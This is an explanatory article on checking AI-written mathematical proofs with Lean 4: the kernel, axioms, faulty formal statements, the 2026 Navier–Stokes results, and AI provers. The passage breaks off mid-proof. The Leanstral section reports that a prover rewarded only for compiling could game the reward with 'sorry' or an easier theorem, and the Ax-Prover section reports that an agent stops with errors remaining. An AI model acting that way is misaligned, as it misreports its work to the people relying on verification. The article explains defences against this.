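# Checking AI Reasoning and AI-Written Code with Proof Assistants such as Lean 4

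## What a proof assistant does and why it can check an AI

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. It checks every step of those proofs mechanically. Mathematicians use proof assistants to check long arguments, and engineers use them to prove that software or hardware does what its designers intended. AI systems have recently begun to write formal proofs, some too long for anyone to read through. Much of that work uses Lean, whose current version is Lean 4.

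Computers can help find a proof or verify one, a distinction made at the start of Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*. Automated theorem provers focus on finding proofs. Their designers aim for power and speed, but a bug in the search can produce a false result. Proof assistants focus on verification and require every inference to be justified by definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. Lean's designers wanted it to support automatic search while still requiring a complete proof of each result.

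Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. He had earlier created Z3, an automatic solver that caught thousands of defects in Microsoft's code. But according to slides from a 2026 Lean talk, Z3's proofs about whole programs were brittle, and a minor edit to the code could break them. The timeline in *About*, from the Lean FRO, the non-profit that now develops Lean, dates the creation of Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, to July 2017. AI systems began using Lean at scale in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By September 2026 the timeline includes Anthropic's announcement of a Lean formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem.

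Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are also proof assistants. In *Lean*, lecture notes from an MIT course, Freer and Subramanian (2026) rate both ahead of Lean for verification in computer science. Dafny is a programming language with an automatic verifier. The programmer specifies what the code should do, and a solver tries to prove that the code does it. This is convenient, but the result depends on much more software being correct than a Lean proof does.

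### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Programmers use types to rule out mistakes. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and a function that expects a number will not accept text. In Lean, `t : T` means that t has type T, and Lean uses the same notation for logic. A statement such as 2 + 3 = 5 is itself a type, and the terms (expressions) of that type are its proofs. To prove a statement, one writes a term of that type. If the statement is false, no such term exists, provided Lean's logic is sound. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has a particular type, which a program can do by following rules.

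Lean's textbook explains what counts as a proof for each logical connective. A proof of "if p then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q, and using the implication means applying the function. A proof of "p and q" is a pair of proofs, one for each part. A proof of "for every x, p holds of x" is a function that takes any x and returns a proof that p holds of it. A proof that p holds of some x normally consists of a particular x, called the witness, and a proof that p holds of it. Logicians call this treatment of proofs as programs the Curry–Howard correspondence. Lean also treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so a machine's proof, however clumsy, establishes as much as a mathematician's.

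### A worked example: the sum of two even numbers

The following file, lightly adapted from the chapter on quantifiers in Lean's textbook, proves that the sum of two even natural numbers is even.

```lean
def IsEven (a : Nat) : Prop := ∃ b, a = 2 * b

theorem even_plus_even {a b : Nat}
    (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) : IsEven (a + b) :=
  Exists.elim ha (fun k (hk : a = 2 * k) =>
  Exists.elim hb (fun m (hm : b = 2 * m) =>
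    Exists.intro (k + m)
      (calc a + b
        _ = 2 * k + 2 * m := by rw [hk, hm]
        _ = 2 * (k + m)   := by rw [Nat.mul_add])))
```

The first line defines a number a as even if there is a number b with a = 2b. (`Prop` is the type of statements.) The theorem's formal statement runs from the word `theorem` to the sign `:=`, and everything after that sign is the proof. The statement means that, given a proof `ha` that a is even and a proof `hb` that b is even, a + b is even.

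`Exists.elim ha` takes the first hypothesis, that a is even, and gives a number k and the equation a = 2k, named hk. The next line does the same for b, with the names m and hm. `Exists.intro (k + m)` then supplies k + m as the witness that a + b is even, which leaves a + b = 2(k + m) to prove. The `calc` block proves this by replacing a and b with 2k and 2m, then applying the distributive law, which is in Lean's library as `Nat.mul_add`.

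The instructions after `by` are tactics. A tactic is a small program that constructs a piece of proof so the author doesn't have to write it out. `rw`, short for "rewrite", finds the left side of a given equation in the current goal, replaces it with the right side, and closes the goal if its two sides are then identical. While the author works, Lean displays the available hypotheses and the remaining goal. Freer and Subramanian compare the process to a game in which tactics are the moves and the player wins when no goal is left. Some tactics do more in one step. `simp`, for example, searches through many known equations on its own. But every tactic must produce a proof term.

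That term goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects finished proofs. In the term, explicit applications of substitution and of `Nat.mul_add` have replaced the `rw` instructions. The kernel works out the type of the whole term from the types of its parts. The two steps of the calculation give two equations, transitivity joins them into a + b = 2(k + m), and `Exists.intro` turns this into "there is a number c with a + b = 2c". The theorem's declared type is `IsEven (a + b)`, which is written differently, so the kernel unfolds the definition of `IsEven` and finds that the two agree. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernel, identifies this comparison of the inferred type with the declared type as the step that actually checks a theorem. Once the theorem has passed, later proofs can cite it by name.

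Suppose the author, human or AI, gets the last line wrong and writes `2 * (k * m)`. The step is false in general. For example, when k = 1 and m = 3, the left side is 8 and the right side is 6. The `rw` tactic finds nowhere to apply the distributive law, and Lean reports an error at that line. Even if a bug made `rw` report success and pass on a defective term, the kernel would infer a type that did not match and reject the proof. The theorem is still true, and a failed proof is not evidence that a statement is false.

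Suppose instead that the author cannot see how to do the last step and writes `sorry` in place of `by rw [Nat.mul_add]`. The file now compiles. Lean gives the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'" but lets other theorems cite this one as though the proof were complete. This lets people sketch a long proof first and fill the gaps later, but it also means that a file can compile when its theorems have not been proved.

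### Axioms

`sorry` uses an axiom called `sorryAx`. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof because someone has declared it, and `sorryAx` supplies a proof of any statement. An axiom that a user declares can also make any statement provable. Lean's *Axioms* chapter gives an example in which one line declares that a contradiction holds and the next derives 2 = 5. The kernel correctly accepts the derivation because 2 = 5 follows from a contradiction. Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest.

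What Lean can do is keep account. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists every axiom on which its proof relies, including those that come in through other theorems. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when one forms a new type by treating related objects as the same, related objects do become equal. Mathlib uses this to build the integers and the real numbers, among much else.
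- `Classical.choice`: from any type that has at least one element, one may pick an element without saying which. This gives Lean the usual classical logic, in which one can prove that something exists without producing an example.

If the list for `even_plus_even` contained `sorryAx`, a reader would know that the proof has a gap, even if the gap was in a different file.

### Why only the kernel needs trust

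Lean is a large piece of software, with an editor interface, extensible notation and many tactics, but the correctness of a proof does not depend on most of it. The kernel is the program that checks proofs, and Freer and Subramanian put the reference kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++. A reader can ignore how the author found a proof term and rely only on the program that checks it, a property computer scientists call the de Bruijn criterion.

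Aesop, a Lean library that searches for proofs automatically, uses a data type that breaks the rules of Lean's logic. The kernel would reject this type in a proof, so Aesop's developers marked it "unsafe" and used it in the search code. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that this doesn't make Aesop's proofs less reliable, because the kernel checks each one from scratch. The kernel can check proofs written by a language model in the same way, without relying on the model to be correct.

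Relying on a proof checked by Lean still requires trusting that Lean's logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, and that the computer runs the kernel faithfully. These assumptions belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to count but that nobody has proved. Other programmers have written independent checkers, so one implementation may catch an error in another.

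### Finding a proof and checking one

In the example, somebody had to come up with the witness k + m, which is easy to guess but isn't given in the statement. The kernel only had to check it. In research mathematics, finding a proof is much harder than checking one. It may take years, and no procedure guarantees success, while checking a finished formal proof takes only computing time.

Freer and Subramanian compare a proof term to a certificate in cryptography, which may be very hard to produce but which another party can verify with little computation and without trusting the producer. The method therefore suits language models, which make mistakes in confident, fluent prose. If a model produces a thousand attempts at a theorem and the kernel rejects 999, the failed attempts waste computation but do not make the accepted proof any less reliable. Developers can also use the kernel's clear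 pass-or-fail result as a training signal.

Unlike the kernel, a human referee reads for the ideas, skips steps that look routine, and may miss the one that fails. No mathematician can personally verify every result that new work depends on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes how mathematicians instead rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, spent much of 2019 on one proof and still reported "small lingering doubts" about it. In 2020 he asked the Lean community to check it. A team led by Johan Commelin did so with only minor corrections, and simplified the argument without fully understanding it, which a referee could hardly have done. However, a referee would notice if a paper proved something other than what its title announced, which the kernel does not check.

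One could also ask a second language model to judge the first. This takes little effort and works on ordinary text, without translation into Lean. But the second model also makes mistakes, and it has no small core that someone could audit to trust the rest. Two models with similar training may overlook the same gap, and the judge may give a well-written argument more credit than it deserves. Writing quality does not affect the kernel's result, because comments, style and explanations are not part of the term whose type it computes. To use the kernel, though, someone has to write a formal statement and then a complete formal proof.

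### What a formal statement needs

A statement about prime numbers or smooth curves first needs definitions of those objects. Most Lean users take them from Mathlib, which by Freer and Subramanian's count held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors in March 2026. Mathlib is still incomplete, and people working on ambitious projects often have to add the missing theory before they can state what they want to prove.

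For a program, the statement to prove is a specification, a formal account of what the program must do. In Freer and Subramanian's example of a one-bit cipher, encrypting a message twice with the same key must give the message back. A single line of tactics proves this by splitting it into four possible cases.

People used to write all formal statements by hand. Autoformalisation is the attempt to have an AI system translate ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. The translation can introduce errors, and the kernel does not compare it with the original text.

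### Three questions for the reader of a checked proof

The kernel cannot check whether the statement is the right one. Suppose the first line of the example had defined "a is even" as "there is a number b with a = b". Every number would then be even, the theorem would be trivial to prove, and the kernel would accept the proof. Only someone who read the definition and knew what "even" should mean would notice the mistake.

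When an honest author wants to avoid slips, Lean's ordinary check and a look at the axioms are mostly enough to establish that the file is a valid proof of the statement. Lean's reference manual recommends stronger measures for proofs whose authors may be trying to mislead, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

A proof assistant can check that a result is correct, but not that it matters for the user's purpose. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but of no interest to a journal. Similarly, a proof that a program always returns a sorted list doesn't help someone who needs to know that it never leaks a password.

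## Writing the formal statement and checking that it says what is meant

Once a reader trusts the kernel, the main remaining danger is a valid proof of the wrong statement. Provers, the AI systems that write formal proofs, add to this danger even when nobody intends to deceive. If a mistake in the statement has turned a hard theorem into an easy one, a prover that tries thousands of approaches will probably find the easy proof, and the kernel will accept it.

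In September 2026 OpenAI published a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One reader commenting on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post about the event on the blog Computational Complexity, asked how much confidence the Lean file deserved. A commenter who had talked to better-informed people reported that bugs in Lean seem to matter only in examples built to exploit them, and that a wrongly coded problem statement is a more likely failure. Another commenter warned that people who don't know Lean don't know what they have formalised. These remarks are casual and mostly anonymous, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also says that people must still make sure the Lean statement is equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove.

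As proofs become easier to produce, writing and checking the formal statement becomes a larger share of the work. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* estimates that formalising OpenAI's 166-page paper would take 132,800 hours of human work, based on an old estimate of forty hours per textbook page and an assumption that research is twenty times harder. OpenAI's system took 17 hours, though the comparison is rough because elapsed time on a large computing system is not equivalent to a person's working hours. One of Cook's readers replied that the bottleneck moves to the question "did I write down the right thing?", although easier proofs also make it easier to try different versions of a statement.

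### How a statement goes wrong

Take the claim "n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n". A literal translation into Lean looks like this:

```lean
theorem pred_less (n : Nat) : n - 1 < n := by omega
```

The `omega` tactic proves simple facts about whole numbers, and here it fails. The type `Nat` starts at 0 and has no negative numbers, so Lean's subtraction on it stops at 0. In Lean, 2 − 3 = 0 and 0 − 1 = 0. At n = 0 the theorem therefore claims that 0 is less than 0. Someone who didn't know the convention could find the problem by trying small cases:

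```lean
#eval (List.range 4).map fun n => (n, n - 1, decide (n - 1 < n))
-- [(0, 0, false), (1, 0, true), (2, 1, true), (3, 2, true)]
```

Each triple gives n, Lean's value for n − 1, and whether the inequality holds. Only n = 0 fails. There are two natural repairs:

```lean
theorem repair_a (n : Nat) (hn : 0 < n) : n - 1 < n := by omega
theorem repair_b (n : Nat) : (n : Int) - 1 < n := by omega
```

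`repair_a` adds the condition that n is positive. `repair_b` keeps every natural number but does the subtraction in the integers, where 0 − 1 is −1. Lean accepts both, but its check doesn't show whether the author counts 0 as a natural number. If the author does, only `repair_b` covers the whole claim; otherwise `repair_a` is just as good.

In this case the mistranslation was false, so nobody could prove it and the error came to light. The same convention can also make a false claim provable. No number equals itself minus one, but Lean accepts this:

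```lean
example : ∃ n : Nat, n - 1 = n := ⟨0, rfl⟩
```

Division has a similar convention. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, and Mathlib sets x / 0 = 0 for real numbers, so 1 / 0 = 0 is a theorem. This lets users write a fraction without first proving that the denominator is nonzero. Mathlib puts that condition in the theorems that need it, such as x / x = 1 for nonzero x. Lean users call these arbitrary outputs junk values, and they occur outside arithmetic too. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, a Lean file that states an open problem about fluids, defines the divergence of a velocity field, which measures how much fluid flows out of a point. An incompressible fluid has divergence 0 everywhere. Where the field has no derivative, the definition returns 0 as a junk value, so a field with no derivative anywhere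 would count as incompressible for no physical reason. The file avoids this by also requiring a solution's velocity to be smooth, meaning that it has derivatives of every order.

Leaving out a condition like that is easy because informal texts often leave it to the context. A mathematician who asks for whole numbers whose cubes satisfy x³ + y³ = z³ means positive ones, and Fermat's Last Theorem rules them out. Without the word "positive", the formal version has a trivial solution:

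```lean
example : ∃ x y z : ℕ, x^3 + y^3 = z^3 := ⟨0, 1, 1, by norm_num⟩
```

Too many conditions can do as much harm as too few. Contradictory hypotheses, like a contradictory axiom, make any conclusion provable:

```lean
theorem anything (n : Nat) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : 5 < n) : n = n + 1 := by omega
```

A theorem that assumes a number is both below 3 and above 5 makes no claim about any number, because no number meets both conditions. The command `#print axioms` gives no warning, since a hypothesis is not an axiom. In a realistic statement, the two conflicting conditions may be several definitions apart. The standard check is to produce an object that satisfies every hypothesis at once, which shows that the hypotheses do not contradict each other.

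Definitions cause trouble when they have a familiar name but an unfamiliar meaning. Suppose an author defines a prime as a number whose only divisors are 1 and itself:

```lean
def MyPrime (p : Nat) : Prop := ∀ d, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p
```

This makes 1 a prime, though mathematicians exclude it, and a reader who trusts the name will miss the difference. Many theorems still hold, including that there are infinitely many primes, but unique factorisation fails because 6 would be both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3.

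### Ways to check a statement, and what each one misses

The most direct check is for an expert to read the statement and trace each definition back to ones they already trust. The expert must know both the mathematics and Lean, because important details can look like notation. Google DeepMind's file requires the fluid equation to hold from time 0 onwards, and it takes the time derivative with `derivWithin`, which at time 0 uses only later times. The ordinary `deriv` would also depend on the velocity at negative times, which has no meaning in the problem, and it would return the junk value 0 if the derivative did not exist at time 0. A specialist in fluids could easily miss the difference. Experts also tend to see what they expect, and `n - 1 < n` looks the same in Lean as it does in a textbook.

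Translating the formal statement back into English can help if the translator, human or AI, has not seen the original. Comparing the two English versions often reveals a lost hypothesis, or "for every" in place of "there is". But a translator who renders `n - 1` as "n minus one" restores the author's intended meaning and hides the fact that Lean evaluates `0 - 1` as 0 for natural numbers. Likewise, the translator will probably render `MyPrime` as "prime", even if its definition is wrong.

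Testing instances found the error at n = 0 in seconds, but it checks only the values someone tries, and Lean cannot simply evaluate most statements about real numbers or fluid flows. Testing instances also misses a statement that is true but doesn't say what was meant. For example, under the earlier definition that makes every number even, "the sum of two even numbers is even" holds in every case. To find the error, a tester would have to try the definition itself on a number that should fail, such as 3.

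When Lean cannot compute with an object, one can check its definition by proving facts that should follow from it. This catches a wrong definition only if at least one of those facts is false under it. Google DeepMind's file, for example, includes proofs that every constant field has divergence 0, that the divergence of a sum is the sum of the divergences where both fields have derivatives, and that multiplying a field by a constant multiplies its divergence by the same constant. All of these would also hold for a definition that always returned 0. Ruling out that definition requires a fact with a nonzero answer, such as that the field v(x) = x has divergence 3 in three-dimensional space. (The file's actual definition, the trace of the matrix of partial derivatives, is the usual one.)

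If a trusted formal version already exists, one can try to prove in Lean that the new statement is equivalent to it. This is the most rigorous of the checks, but any two provable statements are logically equivalent, because one can prove each separately and ignore the other. For example, Lean would accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 is equivalent to the infinitude of primes, although the two statements mean different things. People who use equivalence as an automatic test therefore restrict the tactics, so that the proof has to get from one statement to the other by fairly simple steps. The restricted test can reject a faithful translation if it differs too much from the reference for the permitted tactics to connect them. The reference may also be wrong, as some in published benchmarks have been, and for a new research result there is often no reference.

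A language model can score a formal statement without a reference by judging whether it matches the informal claim. Developers can check thousands of statements this way, more than a panel of experts could read. But the model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the translation, and if it is given only names such as `MyPrime` without their definitions, it has to infer what they mean.

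### How accurate automatic translation is

Researchers who measure statement autoformalisation usually begin with the compilation rate, the share of outputs that Lean accepts as well-formed. Compiling shows that the names exist and the types fit, so every faulty example above would pass, including `pred_less` if the author replaced its proof with `sorry`. Comparing the text with a reference translation is not much better, because `repair_b` differs from the false theorem by only a few characters, and a correct translation may share little wording with the reference. A useful accuracy figure has to count statements with the right meaning.

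One recent system formalizes research-level conjectures, where models commonly fail by referring to Mathlib definitions that don't exist or by being unable to construct missing ones. The system breaks a statement down into its concepts, breaks those down further, and arranges them in a dependency graph. It then looks for existing definitions in Mathlib and builds the formal statement up from them, writing new definitions where Mathlib has none. A separate scorer retrieves the Mathlib definition of each term in the output so that it can compare the informal claim with what the term means in Lean.

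On ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics problems, 91.6% of the system's statements compiled but only 68.5% counted as correct, so about a quarter of the statements that Lean accepted had the wrong meaning. On FATE-X, a harder set of algebra problems from the research literature, the system's final accuracy was 44.0%, against 24.0% for the best competing method. On a set of conjectures in homological algebra, its accuracy was 42.9%, and every other model scored 0%.

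Breaking a statement into its parts clearly helps, especially where other models fail completely, but the results are still far from accurate enough for an unattended process. If each translation had a 68.5% chance of being right and the errors were independent, a chain of ten would be entirely right about 2% of the time. Errors in a real project are not independent, and people or further checks can catch some of them, so this only indicates how quickly the risk grows. Accuracy figures also depend on the scorer, since one that overlooks a convention such as 2 − 3 = 0 will count a faulty statement as correct.

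### The Navier–Stokes problem and its four versions

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For velocity u, pressure p, viscosity ν (the fluid's internal friction) and external force f, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  ∇·u = 0.

The second equation makes the fluid incompressible. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether smooth three-dimensional solutions can break down. In the official description of the problem, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, Fefferman (2022) asks for a proof of any one of four statements, to give solvers "reasonable leeway".

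| Statement | Space | External force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | unbounded | none | every suitable initial velocity has a smooth solution for all time |
| B | periodic | none | the same |
| C | unbounded | smooth, chosen by the solver | for some initial velocity and force, no such solution exists |
| D | periodic | smooth, chosen by the solver | the same as C |

In the periodic versions, the flow repeats in each direction of space. In A and C, the solution must also have bounded kinetic energy.

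C is weaker than the negation of A. If a fluid can break down with no force acting on it, then A is false and C is true, because zero counts as a smooth force. But a proof of C that relies on a nonzero force doesn't settle A. In principle both could be true, since a fluid might never break down without a force and still break down under a suitable one.

Even this carefully written description left out a condition. An erratum adds that in the periodic versions the pressure must repeat as well as the velocity. Without this condition, more flows count as solutions, which can only make it easier to show that one exists (B) and harder to show that none does (D). Google DeepMind's Lean version includes the correction.

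### What OpenAI proved

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) claims to prove versions C and D of the problem. OpenAI had given all four versions to different groups of AI agents, and a group of about 10,000 found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started.

In the main theorem of OpenAI's accompanying paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest. Such a force exists for every positive viscosity, and it is zero outside a bounded region of space and a bounded period of time. The resulting flow is smooth before time 1 and its kinetic energy stays bounded, but its speed grows without limit as time 1 approaches. Any smooth solution with bounded energy that starts from rest under the same force must match this flow before time 1, so no such solution can last for all time.

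The construction is a shrinking vortex. With time τ left, its radius scales as τ^(1/2), its height as τ^(1/2 − h) and its speed as τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a positive number below 1/100. Its kinetic energy scales as volume times speed squared, or τ^(1/2 − 3h), which tends to 0 even as the speed becomes infinite.

Most of the difficulty lies in keeping the force smooth. OpenAI explains that one can put any incompressible flow into the equation and define the force as whatever is left over, so if any force were allowed, one could just pick a flow that breaks down. OpenAI's vortex on its own needs an infinite force in the ring around its core. The construction therefore adds rapidly oscillating pulses there, and their effect on the flow cancels the part of the force that would become infinite. Further corrections leave a force that remains smooth through time 1. The Spanish mathematicians Diego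 Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose work prepared the way, had built singular flows from infinitely many layers. Quanta Magazine reports that each layer had a smooth force but the combination might not, so their solution did not meet the Clay conditions. A Lean statement that omitted the requirement of smoothness at time 1 would look almost the same as the right one but be nearly worthless.

GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, wrote and verified the Lean version. According to the repository description in CodeKK's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, its Navier–Stokes theorems are C and D for every positive viscosity. The repository also has instructions for Comparator, a tool that compares a submitted theorem with a reference statement. The description mentions only "smooth" initial data and forcing, while Fefferman also requires the force in C to decay rapidly in space and time. The force in OpenAI's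 paper meets this requirement because it is zero outside a bounded region and time interval, but a reader has to check the Lean code to confirm that the Lean theorem includes the requirement. Readers can also compare the theorem with the version of C in Google DeepMind's file. If someone proved that OpenAI's theorem implies DeepMind's version, readers would only have to check DeepMind's statement against the Clay text.

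### Whether it answers the original question

OpenAI has a strong case under the official description, which accepts any of the four statements. Fefferman, who wrote the description, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". The European Mathematical Society was more guarded two days after the announcement, writing in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that a major open problem "may finally have been resolved". Under the prize rules, the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) alone decides whether a solution answers the official description, and for Navier–Stokes it will evaluate a resolution in either direction. According to MathWorld, the Institute called the problem "apparently" settled on 11 September, with evaluation still to follow. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

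According to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*, most mathematicians ignore the versions with a force and study a fluid left to itself. Scientific American called forcing the "often-ignored piece of the Clay problem". *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, describes a controversy among mathematicians because OpenAI had designed its force specifically to produce the breakdown, while their central question was whether one can happen without such a force. OpenAI stressed in its announcement that the breakdown develops through the fluid's own motion and not through an infinite force put in by hand. This describes the construction fairly, but it doesn't settle whether an unforced fluid can break down.

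This objection would stand even if the Lean theorem matched C in every detail. Comparing a formal statement with an official text can show that the two agree, but not that the official text captures what people most wanted to know. In this case, the text's author had deliberately allowed several answers of different strength.

A later result may make the disagreement irrelevant. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reported that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's. In September the pair had used a smooth force to prove breakdown for the Euler equations, which have no viscosity. According to Globes, their new proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no external force. If the proof is correct and the initial velocity meets the Clay conditions for unbounded space,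 A is false and C follows with the force set to zero, so both questions have the same answer. Alpöge and Buckmaster published before the final edit because they feared that others would publish first, and Globes reported that their proof still needed thorough checking and had no official recognition.

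## How AI systems produce formal proofs

Given a formal statement, a prover must find a proof that the kernel accepts. *LAMP* (2026), a paper on repairing Lean proofs, traces language-model provers back to OpenAI's GPT-f. GPT-f proposed single proof steps in Metamath, another formal language, while a search procedure chose which partial proof to extend. A prover that OpenAI built for Lean in 2022 worked in much the same way. Developers have since built stronger searches, models that write a whole proof at once, and general coding agents that use Lean as a tool. In their survey *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) treat training, search and agent workflows as overlapping areas, and some systems combine all three.

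### Searching over proof states

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof treats a Lean proof as a game in which tactics are the moves and a position is the list of goals still to prove. A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves, but a tactic may contain any expression, such as the witness k + m in the proof about even numbers. The system cannot try them all, so it uses a trained network to pick out promising tactics. Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a commentary based partly on a talk by one of the developers, explains that the network's estimates guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks more than one move ahead. The search follows a promising sequence of tactics to an unfinished position, tries new tactics there, and uses the outcome to revise the estimates for the moves that led there.

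One tactic can leave several goals that all need proofs. Induction, for example, leaves the case n = 0 and the step from n to n + 1. According to *AlphaProof Paper*, domrigby's notes on a blog post by one of AlphaProof's developers, AlphaProof's search scores such goals together by the hardest one. An easy n = 0 case therefore doesn't make an induction look promising if the step is hopeless.

The network needs far more practice problems than people have written in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how a version of the Gemini model translated about one million problems from ordinary language. AlphaProof's training used 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's (2025) announcement of the research article in *Nature*. Translation errors do less harm in training than in a published theorem,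 because the system can still practice by trying to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. The network trains on each proof that Lean verifies and can then attempt harder problems.

At the 2024 Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all functions with this property". For these, another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, supplied hundreds of candidate answers, according to a passage of the article that a reader quotes in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a forum thread opened by Wieser (2025). AlphaProof also kept training during the contest, on its own variations of the contest problems. Rute (2024) relays examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, such as the same claim for even numbers only, or for numbers below some limit. Learning to prove these easier variations adapts the network to the original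 problem, but it takes time. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and the slowest solutions took up to three days, while human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

### Writing a whole proof and learning from the checker

A model can also write a complete proof, compile it, read the errors and try again. Leanstral 1.5, an openly available prover from Mistral AI, works this way. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes three stages of training. Mid-training continues the model's general training on more relevant material. Supervised fine-tuning then has it imitate worked examples. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, Lean grades them so that no person has to, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

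Mistral AI uses two settings for this last stage. In one, the model must prove or disprove a given theorem. It submits a proof, reads the compiler's response and revises until a proof compiles or the budget runs out. In the other, the model works in a folder of files. It edits them, runs commands, queries Lean for the current goals and adds its own lemmas. When its working text grows too long, the model summarizes it and continues.

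The exact test of success matters because training reinforces any behavior that passes it. If a file only had to compile, a model could earn the reward by using `sorry` or replacing the theorem with an easier one. In the file-editing setting, Mistral AI therefore runs its own version of SafeVerify, a tool that checks the finished work against a list of target theorems.

A pass-or-fail reward also gives no credit for a near miss, and a model that fails every attempt at a problem has no success to learn from. *MathAdv* (2026) reports how much other methods contributed to an older open prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. The base model solved 1.25% of the problems. Fine-tuning on examples raised this to 9.06%, which was most of the gain from training. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 11.25%, and adding a tree search to the trained model raised it to 16.56%.

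Good training examples are scarce, so in *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generate variants of existing formal statements and train on a model's own answers to them. They don't require Lean to verify every variant, so they get more training data, but some of it contains errors.

A model that learns to write proofs does not necessarily learn to judge them. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a test of how well models evaluate Lean proofs, provers tuned for Lean did worse than general models. The paper's explanation is that their training rewards correct proofs but does not teach them to detect errors. Such a prover relies on Lean to detect its failures, and it can solve many more problems when it has room for more corrections. Mistral AI reports that Leanstral, given eight attempts at each of 672 university competition problems, solved 44 with 50,000 tokens (word fragments)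 per attempt and 587 with 4 million.

### Giving a general coding agent access to Lean

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and act on the results. In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) connected an existing coding agent, Claude Code, to Lean without further training. The connection lets the agent see the goals at any point in a proof, try several tactics at the same place, and search Mathlib by meaning. The agent can also query other models for suggestions. One of its tools, the informal prover, uses Gemini 3 Pro to write an argument in ordinary language and a second copy of the model to criticise it. The tool accepts an argument only after three separate checks find it correct, and otherwise revises it up to 20 times.

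Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a North American contest for undergraduates. Its main model was Claude Opus 4.5, but it also relied heavily on other models. Adding the informal prover raised the number of problems solved from four to eleven. The last problem, A5, needed a special procedure and a hint from GPT-5.2.

Ax-Prover divides the work among three agents, each a general model with its own instructions. One assigns tasks and passes on feedback, one writes the proof, and one checks it. Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ax-Prover* that they need a separate checking agent because the writer sometimes stops while errors remain. On 100 hard competition problems, the writer averaged about 101 tool calls per run, and roughly two-thirds edited the file or used Lean to check for errors.

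Designers of such agents must also decide how long a model should work before it summarises its progress and starts afresh. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *h1* with a simple loop built at Meta. On 100 competition problems, the model solved 50 when it summarised after every turn, 72 with ten turns between summaries, and 60 with 200 turns. Frequent restarts discard useful context, but a very long context seems to make the model less productive.

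### One theorem from error to acceptance

Breen and colleagues print attempts by several systems at a theorem from quantum mechanics. An observable, a quantity that one can measure, is a Hermitian matrix. This means that reflecting the matrix across its diagonal and replacing each entry with its complex conjugate gives the same matrix back. Diagonal entries stay in place under the reflection, so each one equals its own conjugate and must be a real number. Claude Sonnet 4, with no access to Lean, wrote this proof (some names changed):

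```lean
theorem diag_real {n : ℕ} (A : Observable n) (k : Fin n) :
    (A.matrix k k).im = 0 := by
  have herm := A.hermitian
  rw [Matrix.IsHermitian.ext_iff] at herm
  specialize herm k k
  rw [Matrix.conjTranspose_apply, Matrix.star_apply] at herm
  exact Complex.ext_iff.mp herm.symm |>.2
```

Lean stopped at the second `rw` because it could not find the pattern `Matrix.conjTranspose ?M ?j ?i` in the expression `star (A.matrix k k) = A.matrix k k`, where `star` means the complex conjugate. The earlier lines have already unfolded the conjugate transpose, so this expression is what the argument needs, and the first repair is to delete the failing line. Lean would then reject the last line, which shows only that the entry and its conjugate have equal imaginary parts, not that these parts are 0. A prover with a search tool could look for the missing fact in Mathlib, which has a theorem that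 a complex number equals its conjugate exactly when its imaginary part is 0.

Ax-Prover, running the same model with Lean tools, used that theorem in a separate run. Lean accepted its proof, shown here slightly condensed:

```lean
theorem diag_real {n : ℕ} (A : Observable n) (k : Fin n) :
    (A.matrix k k).im = 0 := by
  have hA : A.matrix.conjTranspose = A.matrix := by exact A.hermitian
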